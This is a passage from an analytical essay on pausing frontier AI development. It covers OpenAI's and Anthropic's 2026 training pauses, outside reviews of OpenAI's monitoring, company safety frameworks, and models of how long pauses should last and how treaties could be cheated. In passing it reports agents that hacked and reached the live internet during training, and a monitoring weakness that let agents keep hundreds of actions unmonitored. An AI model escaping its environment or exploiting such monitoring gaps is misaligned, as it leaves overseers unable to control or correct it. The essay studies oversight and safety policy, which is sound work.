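| Outside tests of hacking ability in Anthropic's unreleased models | None before it ended | Over by 31 August |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | For those still paused, a manual review or an updated monitor | Several weeks for most; some still paused on 31 August |
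| OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Gap fixed and more red-teaming done | 11 days or slightly less |

### When the paused company is the judge

In all five cases, the company that stopped the work also decided when to restart it. Nobody else had a veto, which is probably the main reason the pauses were so short. OpenAI could find a weakness, repair it and resume in under two weeks, while the US government took 38 months to replace its policy on enhanced viruses.

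In August and again in September, OpenAI was really waiting until it had enough confidence in its own safeguards. A company can meet that condition once its managers are convinced, and they may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether better safeguards or the rising cost of waiting convinced them. The biologists of the 1970s also judged their own work, but they published the containment rules under which it would resume, and anyone could criticise those rules.

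OpenAI's confidence also proved misplaced at least once. The September incident happened about three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run under the new requirements. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the argument that the training was safe enough to go ahead, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet.

OpenAI's emergency procedures did not work as planned either. In August, the company had announced that staff should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. NDTV Profit reports that in September an automatic shutdown failed, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. If the alert was highest-priority, they took five times as long as the rule allowed. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both the rule and the failure, because outsiders could not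 otherwise make this comparison.

### What outside reviewers had checked

Between 21 July and 11 August, two nonprofit organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, had each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's monitoring system from the inside. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI later told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards. When METR and Redwood announced their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed, they said they had not verified the fixes.

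They had also assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, two months before the September incident, so even if they had verified every fix, their review could not have shown whether OpenAI had closed the gap that caused the second pause. No other outside reviewer is known to have confirmed before 1 October that the gap was closed.

The public saw little of the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not disclose what it had removed, although they expect more openness in future. Companies reasonably worry that an evaluator with access to their code might take secrets to a rival.

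Outside confirmation would also take time. The pilot review lasted three weeks, about twice as long as the September pause, and the summary appeared ten weeks after the review ended. Reviewers testing only whether one gap was closed could presumably have worked much faster, so waiting for them might have added days rather than months to the pause.

### Promises made in advance

OpenAI and Anthropic improvised these pauses after something had gone wrong. Anthropic had earlier committed to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. This commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. In the revised policy, version 3.0, Anthropic explains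 the change by citing the danger of one developer pausing to add safety measures while others carry on.

The new version relies more on public disclosure. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and a report on risks every three to six months. Anthropic accepts that missing its goals would "reflect poorly" on it, but says they are not hard commitments. Readers can therefore see whether Anthropic has missed its goals, but Anthropic does not have to stop anything if it has.

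The earlier commitment was better on paper because it named a trigger and implied a release condition, since training could resume once Anthropic had regained control. But Anthropic had written the commitment and could withdraw it. After doing so, the company still paused some of its training that summer, so the practical loss is hard to judge. Without the commitment, though, nobody can point to a published threshold and say that Anthropic has crossed it and must stop.

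OpenAI has a more general commitment to respond, including by slowing or stopping development, when it finds that continuing would pose "an unacceptable safety risk". It described its August pause as an application of this commitment. Here too, the company itself decides what is unacceptable.

Such vagueness was common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under these criteria, a company should say in advance what level of protection each level of risk requires, and commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot provide it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

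When writing about pauses, most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and did not make clear who would make the final decision or hold a veto. Several also measured their risks against those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. The grades measure what companies had written down by December 2025, which may differ from what they do. The grades also predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy.

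A company may have a legal reason to stay vague about when it would pause. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. But a developer that promised to pause at a defined point and then carried on would surely be easier to fine than one that had promised to consider pausing. The law could therefore discourage specific promises, even though it would be most useful if developers made them.

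### The argument over flexibility

Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of pacing. Within a company, pacing means a series of decisions that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Across the industry, it means coordination with governments, which Anthropic thinks outsiders should be able to verify. Anthropic presents its summer pauses only as the first kind, so by its own account it did not intend them for outsiders to verify.

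Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the company's August pause a positive sign. In remarks reported in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she said the purpose of pacing is for laboratories to give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than to delay for a fixed period.

A flexible pause also lets a company stop only the work it distrusts. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into its more secure environments first, and used smaller runs to study its models while the largest run was on hold. Its pause therefore did not block the research needed to lift it, unlike a broad halt to solar geoengineering.

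OpenAI also reported that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, as saying that the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they affect the pace of its development. It would be hard to dismiss the measures as publicity, although OpenAI also had commercial reasons to prevent another incident.

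One complaint is that the pauses were too small. The commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems* accepts that both companies paused substantially, but says this was nothing like the far broader and much longer pause that the campaign group PauseAI wants. People who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build at all would gain little from an 11-day repair, however well OpenAI carried it out.

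Another complaint is that a company under market pressure may not pause for long enough. Axios saw no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would. It also reported that several senior people had recently left OpenAI, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Departures matter more when only a company's own staff can insist on a longer pause.

Stelling and colleagues concede that discretion may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain, and the events of 2026 partly support this. In August, OpenAI concluded that it needed a broader approach than its existing safety framework. A company that could pause only for reasons it had listed in advance might have had to keep training while it argued about whether any of them applied.

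This is a good argument for letting a company stop when it chooses, but a much weaker one for letting it decide alone when to restart. By late September, OpenAI knew what had failed, so it could have said which attacks the repaired system had to withstand, asked METR or Redwood to confirm the result, and announced the restart on the day it happened. Its models must now pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use, and again before release. But according to its November statement, the company's conclusions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both bodies belong to OpenAI, and the wording does not commit the company to consulting either.

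## What the length of an AI pause changes

The length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has been doubling about every four months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) gives an estimate of 4.2 months, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives roughly four. At a doubling every four months, task length would grow about 2.8-fold in six months (one and a half doublings, or 2^1.5). Over 38 months, the duration of the US funding pause on enhanced viruses, it would double nine and a half times, growing more than 700-fold.

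A pause is more valuable in a fast-moving field, but it also puts a company that pauses alone further behind. If task length doubles every four months, a six-month pause gives researchers ten months with the current models instead of four. If it doubles every two years, the same pause gives them 30 months instead of 24. A company that stopped alone for six months would fall one and a half doublings behind its rivals in the faster field, compared with a quarter of a doubling in the slower one.

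The doubling time does not predict progress during a pause, because it describes a period when companies were adding chips, improving algorithms and training new models. A halt to large training runs would leave the other sources of progress in place, though most progress might stop if the halt also covered research on algorithms. Task length is also an imperfect guide to danger. METR, which publishes the best-known measurements of task length, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

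### When others keep working

Developers who don't observe a pause can catch up with those who do. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might take around six months to catch up. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

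A leader that stops may stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. The AI Futures Project guesses that a rival four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) calculates that, with a six-month lag, this would require about 80% of the follower's progress to come from what it learns from the leader. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to learn, so the follower slows down as it closes the gap. Nobody has measured that share, and a follower that relied entirely on its own research would catch up in about six months.

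Supporters of a treaty answer that governments can bring the followers into the treaty and have inspectors track their chips. This is a good answer if nearly every capable country joins. A country that pauses alone and indefinitely will probably lose its lead within a year or so.

### Chips and algorithms that pile up

Companies could add chips and improve algorithms during any pause, as they could under a fixed-term compute limit. If their computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, they would have four times as much after a one-year pause, so the first training run afterward could be far larger than the last one before it.

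Governments could soften the jump at the end of a pause by raising a compute limit in steps. They could also restrict chips, which would be harder to agree on because companies use the same chips to serve customers. Without either measure, a longer pause makes a sudden end more dangerous and gives the owners of idle chips more reason to lobby for one.

### Safety research without newer models

Some dangers may appear only in models that nobody has built yet. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered some failures only after staff had started using a model trained for long tasks. A pause that froze capability would delay such discoveries, and if it lasted long enough, researchers might be perfecting safeguards for obsolete systems.

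Scher and colleagues agree that much harder alignment problems are likely to appear only in more advanced systems, but add that people might not recover from a failure at that level. They also point out that researchers have not solved the easier problems. Users can still trick current models into giving forbidden answers, and models still find unintended ways to score well in training. These problems could keep researchers busy for years, so the objection that a pause would keep them from studying the harder ones is weak against a short pause and stronger against one that lasts decades.

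### Lost benefits and a pause that never ends

Better AI might bring new medicines and faster economic growth. A pause would delay these benefits for most people, but someone who dies during the pause of a disease that better AI would have helped cure loses them entirely. The size of these losses depends on what the next models would have added, which nobody knows. Scher and colleagues accept the losses because they think an uncontrolled superintelligence would destroy far more than a delay would.

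The loss would be greatest if the pause became permanent, whether through one government's veto or through the kind of neglect that held up American research on in vitro fertilization for thirteen years. AI companies have far more money and political influence than fertility researchers did, so neglect alone would probably not delay them that long, but their influence could also end a pause too early.

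### Ending before anyone understands the danger

Leaders can still shorten a pause that is too long, but may be unable to undo the harm from one that is too short. The decision to resume would also rest on evidence from weaker models than the ones companies were about to train.

Pauses can end before people have dealt with the danger, as the flu researchers' pause did in 2013 and OpenAI's did in August 2026. In both cases the work could stop again. But in the scenario Gan uses, AI gains half its remaining capability in the last three months before it surpasses human experts, which leaves very little time to notice a mistake and stop.

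Suppose researchers need one, three or ten years to make AI safe, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. A one-year pause is too short in two of the three cases. A ten-year pause is always long enough but lasts 5.3 years longer than needed on average. Yearly reviews would avoid most of that excess if the reviewers could recognise success, but they could also end the pause too early. If ten years are needed and each of the nine earlier reviews has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring AI safe, the chance that the pause ends too early is 37% (1 − 0.95⁹).

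The best argument for resuming anyway is that more time may not bring more understanding. Researchers might need models that the pause forbids, or they might be working on the wrong problem. A longer pause is useful only if they learn something during it, and in the other paper Gan tries to work out how much they would need to learn.

### A model of how long is long enough

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator can promise both to keep the danger below a set level and to finish development on time. The scenario starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Without restrictions, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control. These figures are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and many experts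 would put the risk much lower.

The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe threatens at a given moment:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger per month of running the current model, k is the danger of each unit of added capability, speed is how fast capability is growing, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause removes the danger from new capability but not the danger from running the current model. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers by the same proportion.

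The regulator's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, which would mean about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe if it lasted a whole month. The lead is 12 months, the time a rival would need to catch up, so no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. During the pause, the company moves the chips it was using for capability research to safety research. It then develops AI along the same path and at the same speed as it would have done without the pause, but with more safety knowledge. The shortest pause that keeps the resumed work below the ceiling is:

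δ(t) = the largest value, over all later dates u, of [ln(λ(u) / c)]₊ / (m(t) × R(t, u))

- δ(t) is the length of the pause in months.
- t is the date when the pause starts, and u is any later date before development would have finished without a pause.
- λ(u) is the hazard at date u without the pause.
- c is the ceiling.
- ln is the natural logarithm, and the small plus sign means that negative results count as zero.
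- m(t) is the safety knowledge gained in each month of the pause.
- R(t, u) is the share of that knowledge that still works on the models of date u.

The number of months a pause must last is the total reduction in hazard needed divided by the reduction each month of pausing provides. The regulator also has to check that the hazard was below the ceiling before the pause and stays below it during the pause.

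For example, take a pause that starts immediately, with no loss of knowledge, so R is 1. Without the pause, the hazard peaks at 1.20 a month at the very end. Safety research normally adds 0.086 of knowledge a month, and the extra chips make it 2.16 times as fast, so m is 0.186. The pause must last

ln(1.20 / 0.0492) / 0.186 = 3.19 / 0.186 ≈ 17.2 months.

The lead allows a pause of only 12 months. Roughly tripling the ceiling to 0.15 would cut the required pause to 11.2 months, which just fits. At the original ceiling, halving the pace of learning during the pause would double the required length to more than 34 months. The required length depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured well.

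Gan's harder case needs 35.5 months. As models improve in this version, safety research becomes three times as productive, but half of what researchers learn at the start no longer works on the final models. An immediate pause incurs the full loss of knowledge and comes too early to benefit from the higher productivity. No starting date, however late, satisfies both the ceiling and the 12-month lead.

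A pause that is too short to keep monthly danger below the ceiling the regulator promised can still make people much safer. Even in the harder case, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 30%. In the easier case, it cuts the chance to 15%.

The company could also continue the extra safety work after the pause. With four times as much computing power after a year, it could repeat its original development path using only an eighth of its chips and put the rest into safety. In the easier case, a 12-month pause would then satisfy the ceiling even if safety research were only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Customers would get no service for 30 months. If the productivity were below 57% of his estimate, the company could not keep both promises under any plan.

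### No pause or the whole lead

If the regulator cares only about total risk and sets no monthly ceiling, Gan finds that the best choice is either no pause of this kind or one that lasts the full lead.

When all knowledge carries over, another month of pausing saves m × A − w, where A is all the hazard still to come and w is the monthly hazard of waiting with the current model. At the start, this is 0.186 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.255. What researchers learn in that month reduces A and w by the same proportion, so the next month is worth taking exactly when the first was. When some knowledge is lost, a pause that looks bad at first may become worthwhile later, but once a pause is worthwhile, it stays worthwhile.

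With a ceiling, the regulator has to compare the shortest sufficient pause with the full lead. In the 35.5-month case, there is no such comparison to make, because the shortest sufficient pause is longer than the lead.

The all-or-nothing result depends on the assumption that risk is the only downside of delay. Each extra month still reduces the hazard, but by less than the month before. If people considered losing a month of benefits as bad as adding 0.06 to the hazard, the best pause in the easier case would last about eight months, because each later month would reduce the hazard by less than 0.06. Gan also assumes that researchers learn at a constant rate throughout the pause. If they ran out of good ideas, an intermediate length could be best even without counting lost benefits.

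### Why a mutual pause gets harder to hold

A rival's progress limits how long one country can pause alone, so a longer pause has to be mutual. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies the same kind of model to a leading country and a follower six months behind. If everyone complies and the follower's danger ends when the first country finishes developing its AI, the chance of a global catastrophe falls sharply as the pause gets longer.

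| Pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None, both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone, 12 months | 29% |
| Both countries, 12 months | 27% |
| Both countries, 24 months | 7% |
| Both countries, 36 months | 2.3% |
| Both countries, 48 months | 1.5% |

Whether the follower joins a one-year pause hardly matters, because most of the gain comes from the leader's own safety research. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it can last longer, since a leader that pauses alone loses its lead after 12 months.

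These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, for example by using its AI for defence. If the follower instead continues its work to the end, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause by the leader alone leaves a 94% chance.

Both countries also have to keep complying. Their models stay frozen during the pause, but they keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can progress. If the follower resumed at the start, it would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader. It would need 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after two years. Hidden work may be no harder to detect later in the pause, but inspectors have less time to find it before it succeeds.

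Gan puts illustrative values on each outcome. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats successfully. A cheat caught in time gets 1.0, because the other country resumes the race. Cheating does not pay if inspectors would discover it at a rate of at least

ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

times a month, where w is the number of months they have to find it. With 12 months, the rate is 0.032, which gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unprofitable but hardly enough to reassure anyone who fears a catastrophe. After two years, the required rate is 0.067, so the countries need about twice as much monitoring.

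Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and monitoring costs 27 times the monthly rate of discovery. Neither country will therefore accept a discovery rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 a month. The required rate passes this limit after 18.9 months, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. From then on, monitoring costs each country more than it gains from cooperating, even though neither has pulled further ahead.

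A fixed end date can help because, near the end of a pause, a cheat would not have time to catch up before everyone restarted. On Gan's figures, a 24-month pause reaches that point after 16 or 17 months, before monitoring becomes too expensive, while a 36-month pause would not reach it until month 31.8. An open-ended pause never reaches it. Gan suggests scheduling an earlier restart as one remedy, but does not work out how governments would behave once the restart was close.

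The 18.9-month estimate depends more on his assumptions than on measurements. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to month 31.8, and committing the follower to as much safety research as the leader would extend it to month 25.5. From the start, a follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost. If the countries also stopped adding chips, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months and the problem would largely disappear.

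The payoffs are based on milder risks than the rest of the scenario. With the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would prefer to keep waiting even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to resume would not be believable. As safety research gradually makes a race less deadly, the threat becomes more believable, and cooperation becomes possible between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader resumes at month 36 and finishes first.

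### When to build it, and for whom

Gan's risk model includes an argument against slowing down from Aschenbrenner and Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If the danger comes from living with existing technology, slower progress means more time exposed to it. If the danger comes from each new step, slowing down does not reduce it unless people use the time to make the steps safer. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, slowing development throughout the 18-month scenario raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

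An immediate 12-month pause, however, lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when researchers learn nothing. The company waits while its model is still fairly harmless, then uses the chips it has accumulated to get through the more dangerous stages faster, so accumulated chips are not always a disadvantage. This result assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger from new capability. If rushing makes each step more dangerous, the accumulated chips could increase the risk.

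Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, nearly all of whom will die within a century without some great medical advance. Someone who expected 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it would gain life expectancy from any gamble with less than a 97% chance of death (1 − 40/1,400). Bostrom's simplest model gives a threshold of that size. He does not conclude that such a risk is acceptable, because the calculation leaves out how the gains are shared and whether extra years matter less to someone who already has many.

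In Bostrom's more detailed models, accepting high risks is still often the best choice, and giving extra weight to the worst-off makes him favour an earlier date. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. In Gan's basic result, by contrast, the best time to pause is at the start. They disagree partly because Bostrom expects safety research to go faster once researchers have a nearly finished system to study. When Gan makes research more productive later and lets early knowledge fade, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9.2, but the delay reduces the risk by only another three percentage points. Waiting too long is worse, because the model people are living with during the pause is already dangerous.

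Whose interests count matters most for long pauses. Suppose superintelligence would either save everyone alive or kill them all, and 1% of people die each year without it. If the risk of extinction is 20% now, a year's delay is worthwhile for existing people only if it cuts the risk to about 19.2% or less. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would barely affect them.

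By this test, the first three years of Gan's mutual pause are easily worthwhile for people alive today. The fourth cuts the risk from 2.3% to 1.5%, just short of the 1.3% they would need. People who count only existing lives and people who count future ones can therefore agree on a pause of a few years but disagree about extending it. If they define the end condition only as "when AI is safe enough", they postpone that disagreement.

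In his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to study the timing that minimises the risk to humanity as a whole, but left it out to keep the paper from growing longer. A reader complained in the discussion that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he was examining one part of a fuller moral view and would not endorse it as the whole. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

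Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He worried that selfish people who wanted to survive would accept even higher risks. Better safety techniques might then fail to make the world safer, because they could lead such people to use a dangerous system they would otherwise have left alone. The same could happen with a pause if partial progress on safety led the people in charge to end it while the risk was still higher than everyone else would accept.
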